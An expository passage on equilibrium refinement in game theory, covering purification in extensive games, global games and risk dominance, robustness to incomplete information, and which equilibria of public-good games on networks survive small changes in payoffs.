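Purification can discard equilibria in games with several stages, because these games often have ties at points that play never reaches. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add independent shocks to each player's payoff at every possible end of the game. They call a strategy profile purifiable if it is a limit of equilibria for at least one sequence of vanishing shocks, and strongly purifiable if it is a limit for every sequence. In finite games with generic payoffs where players observe all earlier moves and no player moves more than once along any path, the backward-induction profile is strongly purifiable and no other profile is purifiable.

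This changes when a player can move again, as in the centipede game. Suppose player 1 can end the game with payoffs of (4, 1) or pass. Player 2 can then end it with (2, 8) or pass. Finally, player 1 can end it with (16, 4) or pass, which gives (8, 32). By backward induction, each player would end the game at every move.

Suppose that, with a small probability ν, player 1 gets an extra 20 from the final outcome (8, 32) and so wants to pass twice, and that all other shocks are negligible. If player 1 without the shock passes at the first move with probability about 6ν, then a player 1 who has passed once will pass again with probability 1/7. Player 2 is then indifferent, because passing gives (6/7)·4 + (1/7)·32 = 8. If player 2 passes with probability 1/7, player 1 without the shock is also indifferent at the first move, because passing gives (6/7)·2 + (1/7)·16 = 4. As ν goes to zero, the probability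 that player 1 ends the game immediately approaches 1, but player 2 would still pass with probability 1/7 if given the chance.

Bhaskar and Stinchcombe show that every purifiable profile still leads to the backward-induction outcome, so the limit differs from backward induction only in what players would do later. If each player's shocks have the same distribution at every possible ending of the game, the backward-induction profile is again the only purifiable one. Neither result fits laboratory behaviour well, since Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of players end centipede games at the first move.

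With identically distributed shocks, purification also selects the outcome of the beer–quiche game in which both types choose beer and rules out the one in which both choose quiche. This agrees with Dilmé's result for sequentially stable outcomes. But Bhaskar and Stinchcombe find that such shocks cannot in general justify forward induction, the idea that players should interpret an unexpected move as part of a rational plan.

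In games without a final period, independent shocks can eliminate equilibria that depend on players remembering the past. Suppose each person lives for two periods, with two units of food when young and none when old, but would prefer one unit in each. A young person can give one unit to the current old person, and the next generation sees whether they did. In one mixed equilibrium, the young give if the previous generation gave, and otherwise give with a probability that makes the previous generation indifferent between giving and not giving.

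Now suppose each young person feels a small, private pleasure or displeasure from giving. The gain from giving depends on that feeling and on how the next generation will respond, but not on what the previous generation did. Since almost nobody is exactly indifferent, the young behave the same way whether or not the previous generation gave. Giving therefore earns no reward, and the equilibrium no longer exists. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) combines purifiability with a limit on players' memory to justify focusing on Markov equilibria, in which past events influence behaviour only if they affect current or future payoffs.

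## Slightly different private signals about the payoffs

Independent shocks remove almost no equilibria, because a player's own shock carries no information about anyone else's. The result changes if all players are unsure about the same payoff and each observes it with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) calls this a global game and proves that, with two players and two actions, only one prediction remains as the errors shrink to zero.

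### The investment game

Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. Suppose first that both players know θ. Each player does better by investing if θ is above 1 and by staying out if θ is below 0, whatever the other player does. If θ is between 0 and 1, "both invest" and "both stay out" are both strict equilibria.

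Now suppose each player sees only a signal equal to θ plus an error, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, simplify the calculation by treating all values of θ as equally likely beforehand. A player with signal x then has an expected value of x for θ. Because the two signals differ by both players' independent errors, this player believes the other's signal is normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation √2σ.

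If the other player invests only at signals above a cutoff k, investing at signal x has an expected payoff of

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. The second term is the probability that the other stays out, which costs an investor 1. The payoff rises with x, so it is zero at exactly one signal, b(k), and the best response is to invest above b(k). A higher k makes the other player less likely to invest, so b(k) rises with k.

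We can now eliminate dominated choices one after another. Take σ = 0.1.

1. A player with a signal below 0 stays out, because investing pays less than 0 on average even if the other player is sure to invest.
2. The most a player can now hope for is that the other invests at every signal above 0. Even then, investing has a negative payoff below b(0), which is about 0.148.
3. Each player can therefore rule out investment by the other below 0.148, so both stay out below b(0.148), about 0.245. The next bound is 0.314, and the bounds keep rising.
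4. They converge to a cutoff with b(k) = k. At that signal, a player thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below k, so the payoff is k − ½ and k must be ½.
5. The same argument works from the top. A player invests above 1, then above 0.852, 0.755 and 0.686, and these bounds fall to ½.

The only strategy left is to invest when the signal is above ½ and stay out when it is below. This holds for every σ > 0. Smaller errors shorten the steps (at σ = 0.01 the first bound is only 0.027), but the steps still end at ½. As σ goes to zero, both players almost always invest if θ is above ½ and almost always stay out if it is below.

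The argument can start only if extreme values of θ are possible, however improbable. If everyone knew that θ was between 0.2 and 0.8, no signal would make either action dominant, and "always invest" and "always stay out" would both remain equilibria.

The argument also seems to need players who can follow a very long chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin reply that a simple rule of thumb leads to the same behaviour. Under this rule, a player who is unsure which action is better should treat every number of other investors as equally likely. For example, suppose there are three players and investing yields θ, θ − z or θ − 1 when two, one or none of the others invest, with z between 0 and 1. The rule gives a threshold of (1 + z)/3, which is the correct limit.

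### Risk dominance

The threshold of ½ agrees with risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, which earlier reduced to comparing products of payoffs. In general, when a two-player, two-action game has two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Here each player loses θ by deviating alone from the equilibrium where both invest, and 1 − θ by deviating alone from the one where both stay out. Investing is therefore risk dominant exactly when θ² > (1 − θ)², that is, when θ > ½.

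Risk dominance can select the equilibrium that both players like less. At θ = 0.4, each would get 0.4 if both invested, but when their signals contain small errors, they almost always stay out and get 0. Morris and Shin use this to model bank runs and currency crises, in which people act against their common interest because they expect others to do so.

### Why nearly certain knowledge is not enough

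Suppose σ = 0.01 and both players see a signal of 0.4. Both are practically certain that θ is at least 0.2, and if that were common knowledge, investing together would be an equilibrium. They stay out because their knowledge of each other's knowledge is much weaker.

An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When p is above ½, it is never common p-belief that θ is at least k, however high the players' signals are. A player gives this event probability at least p only if their signal is at least σΦ⁻¹(p) above k. To give probability at least p to the other player having such a signal, they need a signal higher by a further √2σΦ⁻¹(p), and each additional level adds the same amount. With p = 0.9 and signals of 0.4, the belief that θ is at least 0.2 holds for only 11 levels.

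When the shocks are independent, a player's own shock reveals nothing about the other players' shocks. So if payoffs are very likely to be as modelled, everyone is always confident that the others think so too, and the same holds for higher-order beliefs. Kajii and Morris (1997) prove in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* that every strict equilibrium survives when players' payoffs are as modelled with high probability and their information is independent.

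### How the selection depends on the information

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions. It assumes that higher actions by others make a player's own higher actions more attractive. In the public-good game, a neighbour's effort makes a player's own effort less attractive, so the theorem does not apply directly. Even where the theorem applies, the surviving profile may depend on the distribution of the errors. In a model of currency crises that Morris and Shin describe, it depends on whether one large trader or the many small traders have better information.

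Uniqueness can also disappear if players watch each other. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) adds private signals about what others are doing and finds that multiple equilibria return once these signals are precise enough. This seriously limits how well the uniqueness result applies to bank runs and riots, where people can see what others are doing.

Public information can reverse the selection while leaving it unique. In an example that Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, take from Morris and Shin, everyone initially believes that θ is normal around a public value y, with variance σ/√(2π). For small σ this is far larger than σ², the variance of the private errors, so y hardly affects a player's estimate of θ. Yet as σ goes to zero, the threshold converges to the solution of

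x = Φ(√π(x − y)).

The threshold is about 0.955 for y = 0 and 0.045 for y = 1. Players with signals near 0.4 therefore invest if y is above about 0.54 and stay out otherwise. The public value shifts a player's forecast of the other's signal only slightly, but the shift is of the same order as σ, which is enough to change the odds that the other player's signal is above the threshold.

### Selecting any rationalisable action

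Weinstein and Yildiz prove that such reversals are possible under very general conditions. An action is rationalisable if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. In the investment game, both actions are rationalisable when players know that θ is between 0 and 1. A player has first-level beliefs about the payoffs, second-level beliefs about the other players' first-level beliefs, and so on. For any rationalisable action and any number k, some arbitrarily small change in the player's beliefs at the first k levels, together with a suitable change at higher levels, makes that action the only rationalisable one.

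Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 sees which. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

- If θ = −0.4, player 1 stays out.
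- If player 2 has received nothing, the probability that θ = −0.4 is 2/3, so player 2 stays out.
- If player 1 has sent a message and had no reply, the message itself was lost with probability 2/3. Player 2 then stays out, so investing pays at most 0.4 − 2/3, and player 1 stays out too.

The same probability of 2/3 applies after any number of messages, so nobody ever invests. But if we replace −0.4 by 1.2, player 1 invests when θ = 1.2. By the same reasoning, each player then expects the other to invest with probability at least 2/3, so investing pays at least 0.4 − 1/3 > 0 and everyone always invests. After many messages, players in both versions know that θ = 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, so an analyst who can observe only those levels cannot tell the two versions apart.

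The general proof also starts from dominant actions. Suppose an action is the unique best reply to some belief about θ and the other player's action. We replace each of the other player's actions in that belief with a type for whom that action is dominant. The first player's belief about θ does not change, but the best reply is now their only rationalisable action. Repeating the construction with the new types preserves beliefs at more and more levels.

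We saw earlier that, for any given equilibrium, some small change in payoffs preserves it. The theorem goes further, because the selected actions need not form an equilibrium. At θ = 0.4, one player can have beliefs from the version in which everyone invests while the other has beliefs from the version in which nobody does. Each then has only one rationalisable action, and each is wrong about what the other will do. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a refinement's prediction is robust to small errors about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalisable strategy, which makes the refinement unnecessary.

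This conclusion depends on the richness assumption that every action is dominant at some possible θ. Penta (2013) objects that this assumption relaxes all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often more than is needed for the application. For instance, if everyone knows that θ is below 1, staying out is always a best reply to staying out, so no change of beliefs can make investing the only rationalisable action.

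### Requiring survival under every small change

Kajii and Morris had proposed a different test a decade earlier, which measures closeness before anyone receives a signal. A game is nearby if, with prior probability at least 1 − ε, each player knows that their own payoffs are those of the original game. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, for small enough ε, every nearby game has an equilibrium with nearly the same distribution of actions.

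This excludes both e-mail games, since θ = 0.4 has a prior probability of only ½. It also restricts the use of public information. Players invest at θ = 0.4 only if y is above 0.54, but then values of θ near 0.4 become extremely improbable as σ shrinks.

Some long chains of beliefs remain possible. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, …, and state n has probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Player 1 cannot distinguish state 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. Player 2 recognises state 0 but cannot distinguish 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. In every state θ is 0.4, except that in state 0 player 2 prefers to stay out whatever player 1 does. At states 0 and 1, player 1 expects player 2 to stay out with probability just over ½, so player 1 stays out too. This makes player 2 stay out at states 1 and 2, and the argument continues until neither player invests in any state. A similar chain cannot make both players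 invest in every state. If player 2 always invested in state 0, player 1 would expect investment with probability barely above ½, but would need a probability of 0.6 to invest.

Kajii and Morris turn this difference into a general condition. An equilibrium is p-dominant, for a list of probabilities pᵢ, if each player i's action is a best reply whenever i assigns probability at least pᵢ to the others playing their equilibrium actions. If the pᵢ sum to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. In the investment game, pᵢ is θ for staying out and 1 − θ for investing, so the condition selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In two-player, two-action games with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one is generically the only robust equilibrium.

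The proof uses a surprising fact about beliefs. Suppose the payoffs are as modelled with probability 1 − ε. If the pᵢ sum to less than 1, this is also common belief at the levels pᵢ with probability at least

1 − ε(1 − min pᵢ)/(1 − Σpᵢ),

whatever the players' information. At θ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the bound for staying out is 0.97. There is then an equilibrium in which both players stay out throughout that event, because each is always confident enough that the other will.

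The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows, but there are other sufficient conditions for robustness. An equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players can condition their actions on related private signals. Morris and Shin also report Ui's theorem that a profile is robust if it uniquely maximizes an exact potential. In the investment game, the potential is 0 when both players stay out, θ − 1 when one invests and 2θ − 1 when both do, so the threshold is again ½.

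Some games have no robust equilibrium. In an example by Kajii and Morris, three players arranged in a circle each choose heads, tails or a safe action that pays ¼. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 for differing from the next player, −1 for matching and 0 if the next player chooses safe. Everyone playing safe is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict. But if one player has a small chance of always preferring heads, the players' private information can be set up so that nobody ever plays safe. A player who suspects that this player prefers heads chooses tails, another player responds to that with heads, and so on. The equilibrium therefore survives every sufficiently small change in the payoff table, but a small probability of a large change can eliminate it by affecting what players expect one another to do.

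The objection that such chains are contrived has some support, because every strict equilibrium survives if we fix a maximum number of states before letting ε go to zero. Kajii and Morris respond that the permitted ε should then also depend on the number of states. They take the absence of a robust equilibrium as a sign that the outcome depends on details of the players' information, and they do not offer robustness as a new refinement.

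### What the analyst must know to reject an equilibrium

In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) ask whether an analyst may reject an equilibrium that would be acceptable in games arbitrarily close to the model. They call an equilibrium near strict if it is a limit of strict equilibria of nearby games, and they would hesitate to reject these equilibria. Their answer depends on how a nearby game may differ from the model.

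| What may differ in a nearby game | Which pure-strategy equilibria are near strict |
|---|---|
| Any entry in the payoff table, slightly | All |
| Payoffs at the ends of a game with several stages, slightly, with all players knowing the change | Only some, and in certain games none |
| With small probability, payoffs may be very different, and players may have private information about anyone's payoffs | All |
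| As in the previous row, but each player has private information only about their own payoffs, independently of the others | Those that an arbitrarily small change in the final payoffs can make perfect in the table of complete plans |
| Each player has private information about their own payoffs, which may be correlated with the others' | The same, but allowing correlated mistakes by different players |

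An entry game shows why private information matters. Player 1 can stay out, which pays 0 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, or enter. After entry, player 2 can give way, which pays 1 to each player, or fight, which pays −1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would fight. Small changes in the final payoffs cannot justify this equilibrium, since player 2 would still prefer to give way after entry.

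Now suppose that with probability ε, which may be tiny, player 1 gets 1 from entering whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does better by fighting. Only player 1 knows whether this unusual case holds. There is then a strict equilibrium in which player 1 enters only in the unusual case and player 2 fights after entry, having inferred that case from it. The construction fails if player 2 knows their own payoffs, because player 2 then has no reason to fight entry in the usual case.

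The analyst is therefore justified in rejecting the threat to fight only if confident that player 1 does not know more about player 2's payoffs than player 2 does. This confidence seems reasonable in many cases where a firm is deciding whether to fight an entrant, but less so when the entrant knows more about the market.

Fudenberg and colleagues require only that some sequence of nearby games support an equilibrium, while Kajii and Morris require every nearby game to support it. Fudenberg and colleagues also limit the number of alternative versions of the game, which rules out the ever-longer chains that eliminate strict equilibria in Kajii and Morris's examples.

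### Coordination with neighbours

The chain of dominance arguments also applies to networks. Morris and Shin place players along a line, where everyone knows all payoffs. The payoff from investing at location x is x − 1 plus the weighted share of neighbours who invest, with nearby players counting more. The calculation is the same as for noisy signals, and players invest only at locations above ½. Without links between locations, investing and staying out would both be equilibria at every location between 0 and 1.

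Distant players can therefore determine what happens locally. If x in the payoff varies along the line, staying below ½ everywhere and negative on one stretch, then nobody invests anywhere, provided players interact only over short enough distances. Players on the negative stretch stay out. Those at its edge have about half their neighbours there, so they stay out too, and the effect spreads along the whole line.

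*Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) combines a network with uncertainty about the payoffs. Players want to coordinate with their neighbours only if an unknown state is favourable. Before acting, each learns the private signals of everyone within r links, so as r grows, everyone learns the state. This does not guarantee coordination, because players must also be confident about what their neighbours believe. An efficient equilibrium exists exactly when a condition called network q-beliefs holds. This condition is weaker than common q-belief, which coordination requires when everyone is linked to everyone else. Whether learning leads to efficient coordination depends sharply on the geometry of the network.

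## Which equilibria survive in public-good games on networks

Public-good games on networks need a refinement at least as much as coordination games do. At δ = 1, Bervoets and Faure's lower bound on the share of networks with a continuum of equilibria rises from 66.6 percent with four players to 99.5 percent with ten. They suspect the share tends to 100 percent as networks grow, but could not prove it. These continua can also be large. In one of their nine-player networks, four quantities can vary independently and the result is still an equilibrium.

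Their smallest example beyond the pair is the kite. Players 2, 3 and 4 are all linked to one another, and player 1 is linked only to player 2. The maximal independent sets are {2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The last two have the same size and differ in one member, so they meet the sufficient condition for a continuum, and (1, 0, β, 1 − β) is an equilibrium for every β from 0 to 1.

The kite has one other equilibrium. If player 2 is active, all four efforts must add up to 1, because player 2 benefits from all of them. Player 1 benefits only from the efforts of players 1 and 2, so those two must supply the whole unit. Players 3 and 4 benefit only from the efforts of players 2, 3 and 4, so those three must also supply all of it. Only player 2 belongs to both groups, so player 2 supplies the unit alone and the equilibrium is (0, 1, 0, 0).

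Small changes to the payoffs can mean that a neighbour's effort is a slightly better or worse substitute for a player's own, or that effort costs some players slightly less than others.

### Changing the substitution rate

Suppose all players have the same δ, and it approaches 1. On the pair, (½, ½) survives whether δ approaches 1 from above or below, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) survive only when it approaches from above. No other division survives, because two active players must satisfy x₁ + δx₂ = 1 and δx₁ + x₂ = 1, and when δ ≠ 1 the only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1/(1 + δ), which tends to ½.

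On the line of three, take δ between ½ and 1. The middle player's effort x₂ is at most 1, so it never fully replaces an end player's effort. Each end player therefore contributes the remainder, r = 1 − δx₂, which is positive. If the middle player is active, then x₂ = 1 − 2δr, or

1 − x₂ = 2δr.

But r is at least 1 − x₂, because δ is below 1, and 2δr is larger than r, because δ is above ½. So 2δr is larger than 1 − x₂, and the equation has no solution. The middle player must therefore be inactive, and (1, 0, 1) is the only equilibrium. It stays the same as δ rises to 1, while (0, 1, 0) has no equilibrium near it. Bramoullé and colleagues show that on every star with at least three players, the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes exists at δ = 1 and disappears for any lower δ.

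When δ is slightly above 1, both equilibria of the line persist. At (0, 1, 0) each end player receives δ, which is more than 1, and at (1, 0, 1) the middle player receives 2δ. A third equilibrium lies close to (0, 1, 0). At δ = 1.1 its end players contribute about 0.07 each and its middle player about 0.85. So there are two equilibria near (0, 1, 0) when δ is slightly above 1 and none when δ is slightly below 1. The index of (0, 1, 0) is therefore 0, and that of (1, 0, 1) is +1.

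The argument for the kite is similar. For δ below 1, player 2 again leaves each of the others a positive remainder r = 1 − δx₂. Player 1 supplies r alone. Players 3 and 4 behave like a pair that needs r instead of 1, so each supplies r/(1 + δ). If player 2 is active, then

1 − x₂ = δ(1 + 2/(1 + δ))·r.

The factor in front of r exceeds 1 for every δ above √2 − 1 (about 0.41), and r is at least 1 − x₂, so there is again no solution. Player 2 is therefore inactive, and the only equilibrium is (1, 0, 1/(1 + δ), 1/(1 + δ)). As δ rises to 1, this equilibrium converges to (1, 0, ½, ½). That is the only point of the continuum that survives, and the isolated equilibrium (0, 1, 0, 0) does not survive.

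If δ instead approaches 1 from above, the isolated equilibrium survives, because all of player 2's neighbours receive δ > 1. Near the continuum, player 1 contributes 1 and player 2 contributes 0, while players 3 and 4 have the three equilibria of a pair. The surviving points on the continuum are therefore (1, 0, ½, ½), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1).

On the ring of four, the two players in each opposite pair again make equal efforts, p in one pair and q in the other, and the conditions become p = max{1 − 2δq, 0} and q = max{1 − 2δp, 0}. For every δ above ½, the solutions are p = q = 1/(1 + 2δ), p = 1 with q = 0, and p = 0 with q = 1. All three equilibria of the ring therefore survive whether δ rises or falls to 1.

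More than one equilibrium in a continuum can survive as δ rises to 1. With four players in a line, the equilibria at δ = 1 form two segments, (α, 1 − α, 0, 1) and (1, 0, β, 1 − β), which meet at (1, 0, 0, 1). For δ between about 0.618 and 1, Bramoullé and colleagues find three equilibria. In two of them, one end player contributes 1, their neighbour contributes nothing, and the other two contribute 1/(1 + δ) each. In the third, all four players contribute, but each middle player's contribution, (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²), falls to 0 as δ rises to 1. The equilibria that survive at δ = 1 are therefore (1, 0, ½, ½), (½, ½, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1).

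### Changing unit costs

In the next perturbation, δ stays at 1 and player i has a unit cost cᵢ close to c. Bayer and colleagues define player i's stand-alone effort tᵢ by b′(tᵢ) = cᵢ. The best response becomes max{tᵢ − sᵢ, 0}, so a player with a lower cost aims for a higher total. With the benefit function 2 ln(1 + y), lowering a player's cost from 1 to 0.99 raises the stand-alone effort from 1 to about 1.02.

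On the pair, two active players would need x₁ + x₂ to equal both t₁ and t₂, which is impossible when t₁ and t₂ differ. If player 1's stand-alone effort t₁ is higher, player 1 contributes t₁ and player 2, who wants less than that, contributes nothing. This holds however small the difference is, so only (1, 0) survives if t₁ is always higher, and only (0, 1) survives if t₂ is always higher. Unequal altruism has the same effect, since a small weight on the neighbour's payoff acts like a lower unit cost. If both costs change by the same amount, the whole segment survives.

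Changing costs therefore removes the equal division, while lowering δ removes everything else. When both change together, the result depends on which change is larger. While both players are active, player 1's effort is

x₁ = (t₁ − δt₂)/(1 − δ²),

and player 2's follows by exchanging t₁ and t₂. At δ = 0.99 and t₂ = 1, the efforts are about 0.503 each if t₁ is also 1. If t₁ is 1.005 they are about 0.75 and 0.25, and if t₁ is 1.01 player 1 does nearly everything. Two farmers would therefore share the work equally only if the difference in their costs were small even compared with the amount by which their trials fall short of being perfect substitutes.

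On the line of three, suppose an end player, say player 1, has a higher stand-alone effort than the middle player, so t₁ > t₂. If the middle player were active, the efforts of all three would add up to t₂. Player 1 benefits only from their own effort and the middle player's, which would total at most t₂, but needs at least t₁. So the middle player must be inactive, and (0, 1, 0) does not survive. If neither end player has a higher stand-alone effort, (0, t₂, 0) is an equilibrium and converges to (0, 1, 0).

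The other equilibrium, (1, 0, 1), survives every small change in costs. The end players contribute t₁ and t₃, so the middle player receives almost 2 units, wants only about 1, and still contributes nothing.

The kite combines these two patterns. Player 2 can be active only if no other player has a higher stand-alone effort, so (0, 1, 0, 0) survives only in that case. Near the continuum, player 1 contributes t₁, player 2 contributes nothing, and whichever of players 3 and 4 has the higher stand-alone effort supplies all the effort those two need.

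On the ring, all three equilibria survive. For instance, if t₁ rises to 1.03 and the others stay at 1, the equilibrium in which everyone is active moves from 1/3 each to about 0.343 for players 1, 2 and 4 and 0.313 for player 3. In the specialised equilibria, each inactive player still receives about twice the effort they want.

On the line of four, only specialised equilibria survive when costs are unequal. If each end player has a higher stand-alone effort than their neighbour, only (1, 0, 0, 1) survives. If each middle player has a higher stand-alone effort than the end player next to them, (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) all survive. If players 1 and 3 have higher stand-alone efforts than players 2 and 4 respectively, only (1, 0, 1, 0) survives.

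The following table collects the results. The last column assumes that the ranking of the players' stand-alone efforts stays the same along the sequence.

| Network | Equilibria at δ = 1 | Survivors as δ rises to 1 | Survivors as δ falls to 1 | Survivors when unit costs differ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | (α, 1 − α) | (½, ½) | (½, ½), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) if t₁ > t₂; (0, 1) if t₂ > t₁ |
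| Line of three | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | both | (1, 0, 1) always; (0, 1, 0) if neither t₁ nor t₃ exceeds t₂ |
| Kite | (1, 0, β, 1 − β), (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, ½, ½) | (1, 0, ½, ½), (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) if t₃ > t₄, (1, 0, 0, 1) if t₄ > t₃; also (0, 1, 0, 0) if no other player's t exceeds t₂ |
| Ring of four | (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | all | all | all |
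| Line of four | (α, 1 − α, 0, 1), (1, 0, β, 1 − β) | (1, 0, ½, ½), (½, ½, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) | the same three, (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) | one or three specialised equilibria, depending on whether t₁ or t₂ and whether t₃ or t₄ is higher |

### When an equilibrium survives every small change

Two conditions together guarantee that an equilibrium survives any small change in δ and in unit costs. Let A be the set of active players and G_A the network of links among them. Bramoullé and colleagues write the equilibrium conditions in two parts. The active players' efforts solve the linear system

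(I + δG_A)x_A = 1,

where I is the identity matrix and the right-hand side is a list of ones, and every inactive player receives δsᵢ ≥ 1. With different unit costs, the stand-alone efforts tᵢ replace the ones. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) treats such games as linear complementarity problems, the general name for systems in which each variable is either zero or satisfies its own equation exactly.

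The equilibrium survives if the matrix I + δG_A is non-singular, meaning that the linear system has exactly one solution, and if every inactive player is strictly inactive. Under a small change in δ or the stand-alone efforts, the system still has exactly one solution, which moves only slightly, so the active players' efforts remain positive and the inactive players still receive strictly more than they want. The new profile is therefore an equilibrium of the perturbed game. The same proof covers small differences between players' substitution rates or between links.

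All three equilibria of the ring meet both conditions, as does (1, 0, 1) on the line of three. On the same line, (0, 1, 0) fails because its end players are only weakly inactive, so whether they start contributing depends on the direction of the change in payoffs. On the pair, the matrix condition fails when both players are active. At δ = 1, this condition fails whenever two linked active players have the same other active neighbours, because effort can then shift from one to the other without changing the total that any active player receives.

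An equilibrium can fail a condition and still survive. On the line of four, the middle players are weakly inactive at (1, 0, 0, 1), and both start to contribute when δ falls slightly below 1. But each middle player's contribution discourages the other from contributing, so an equilibrium remains nearby.

At δ = 1, we can check whether a specialised equilibrium survives by counting each inactive player's active neighbours. If every inactive player has at least two, the equilibrium survives every small change, because the matrix is then I and no player is weakly inactive. If some inactive player has only one, the equilibrium still survives when δ falls to 1, because, as Bervoets and Faure note, a maximal independent set gives a specialised equilibrium for every δ ≥ 1.

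Bramoullé and colleagues prove that on any network, all but finitely many values of δ give a finite number of equilibria, with every inactive player strictly inactive. Their proof excludes every δ at which one of the matrices is singular, so at the remaining values both of these conditions hold at every equilibrium, and small changes in δ or costs eliminate no equilibria. Perturbing δ is useful at δ = 1 because most networks have a continuum of equilibria at that value. An analyst who believes that δ is slightly below 1 can get the same selection by setting δ to 0.99 and solving the game. The limit is then a convenient approximation, and its credibility depends on that belief about δ.

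### Why rising substitution favours total effort

The potential P explains the choice between the two equilibria of the line. Since P equals half the total effort at any equilibrium, and its highest maximum is always an equilibrium, the equilibria with the largest total effort are exactly the profiles that maximise P. Write P₁ for the potential at δ = 1. For δ = 1 − h, the potential is

P₁(x) + ½h·x′Gx.

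Let x(h) be a profile that maximises this function, and let z be any equilibrium with the largest total effort at δ = 1.

1. The perturbed potential is at least as high at x(h) as at z, but P₁ is at least as high at z as at x(h). The second term must make up the difference, so x(h)′G·x(h) ≥ z′Gz.
2. Let h go to zero along a sequence for which x(h) converges to some x̄. By continuity x̄ also maximises P₁, so it has the same total effort as z, and x̄′Gx̄ ≥ z′Gz.
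3. At any equilibrium with δ = 1, total effort equals Σxᵢ² + x′Gx. Since the totals are equal, Σx̄ᵢ² ≤ Σzᵢ².

So when δ rises to 1, at least one survivor has the largest total effort of any equilibrium and, among the equilibria with that total, the smallest sum of squared efforts. This gives (½, ½) on the pair, (1, 0, 1) on the line of three and (1, 0, ½, ½) on the kite. Equilibria with a larger sum of squares may survive too. On the line of four, the smallest sum is 1.5, at (1, 0, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 0, 1), but (1, 0, 0, 1), whose sum of squares is 2, survives as a saddle point of the potential.

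The argument also applies to exceptional values of δ other than 1. Call a number λ an eigenvalue of G if Gv = λv for some non-zero list of numbers v, and let λ_min be the lowest eigenvalue. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium whenever δ is below 1/|λ_min|. This bound is 1 for the pair, about 0.71 for the line of three, 0.68 for the kite and 0.5 for the ring. At the bound itself there may be many equilibria, all with the same total effort, and any average of two of them is also an equilibrium. On the ring at δ = ½, opposite players can contribute p and their neighbours 1 − p for any p from 0 to 1. Only the equal division survives as δ rises to ½, as it does on the pair when δ rises to 1. In general, as δ rises to the bound, the equilibrium approaches the one of least norm, which is also the one a small quadratic cost selects in monotone games.

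Small cost differences break ties differently. If player i's stand-alone effort is 1 + haᵢ for fixed numbers aᵢ, the potential gains the term h·Σaᵢxᵢ. By the same reasoning, some survivor has the largest total effort and, among the equilibria with that total, the largest Σaᵢxᵢ. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, prove that for any non-negative weights on players, some specialised equilibrium has the largest weighted effort. With weights 1 + haᵢ, their result shows that a specialised equilibrium attains the maximum described above. If no other equilibrium ties with it, it is the survivor. This is why unequal costs move the outcome to an end of the segment on the pair and the kite, while a lower δ moves it to the middle.

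Neither perturbation selects equilibria by total payoff. On the line of three, raising δ to 1 eliminates (0, 1, 0), although it gives the group a higher total payoff than (1, 0, 1). The second contributor in (1, 0, 1) adds a cost of c, but only the middle player gains from the extra unit, and that gain, b(2) − b(1), is less than c because b′ is below c after the first unit. With b(y) = 2 ln(1 + y) and c = 1, the total is about 3.16 for (0, 1, 0) and 2.97 for (1, 0, 1).

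### Selecting by welfare, sharing limits or players' choices

Pandit and Kulkarni compare equilibria directly by the players' total payoff. Their results depend on how quickly the benefit levels off once a player has the stand-alone amount. They measure this by

σ = (b(n) − b(1))/(c(n − 1)),

where n is the number of players. If σ is close to 1, effort beyond the first unit is worth almost what it costs. Some specialised equilibrium then comes close to the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. Its contributors are the maximal independent set whose members have the most links in total. If σ is close to 0, extra effort is worth almost nothing, so the best equilibrium is the one with the lowest total cost. On networks without cycles, this is the specialised equilibrium with the fewest contributors. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, equal effort costs least. On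 the ring, for example, equal effort uses 4/3 units in total, while each specialised equilibrium uses 2.

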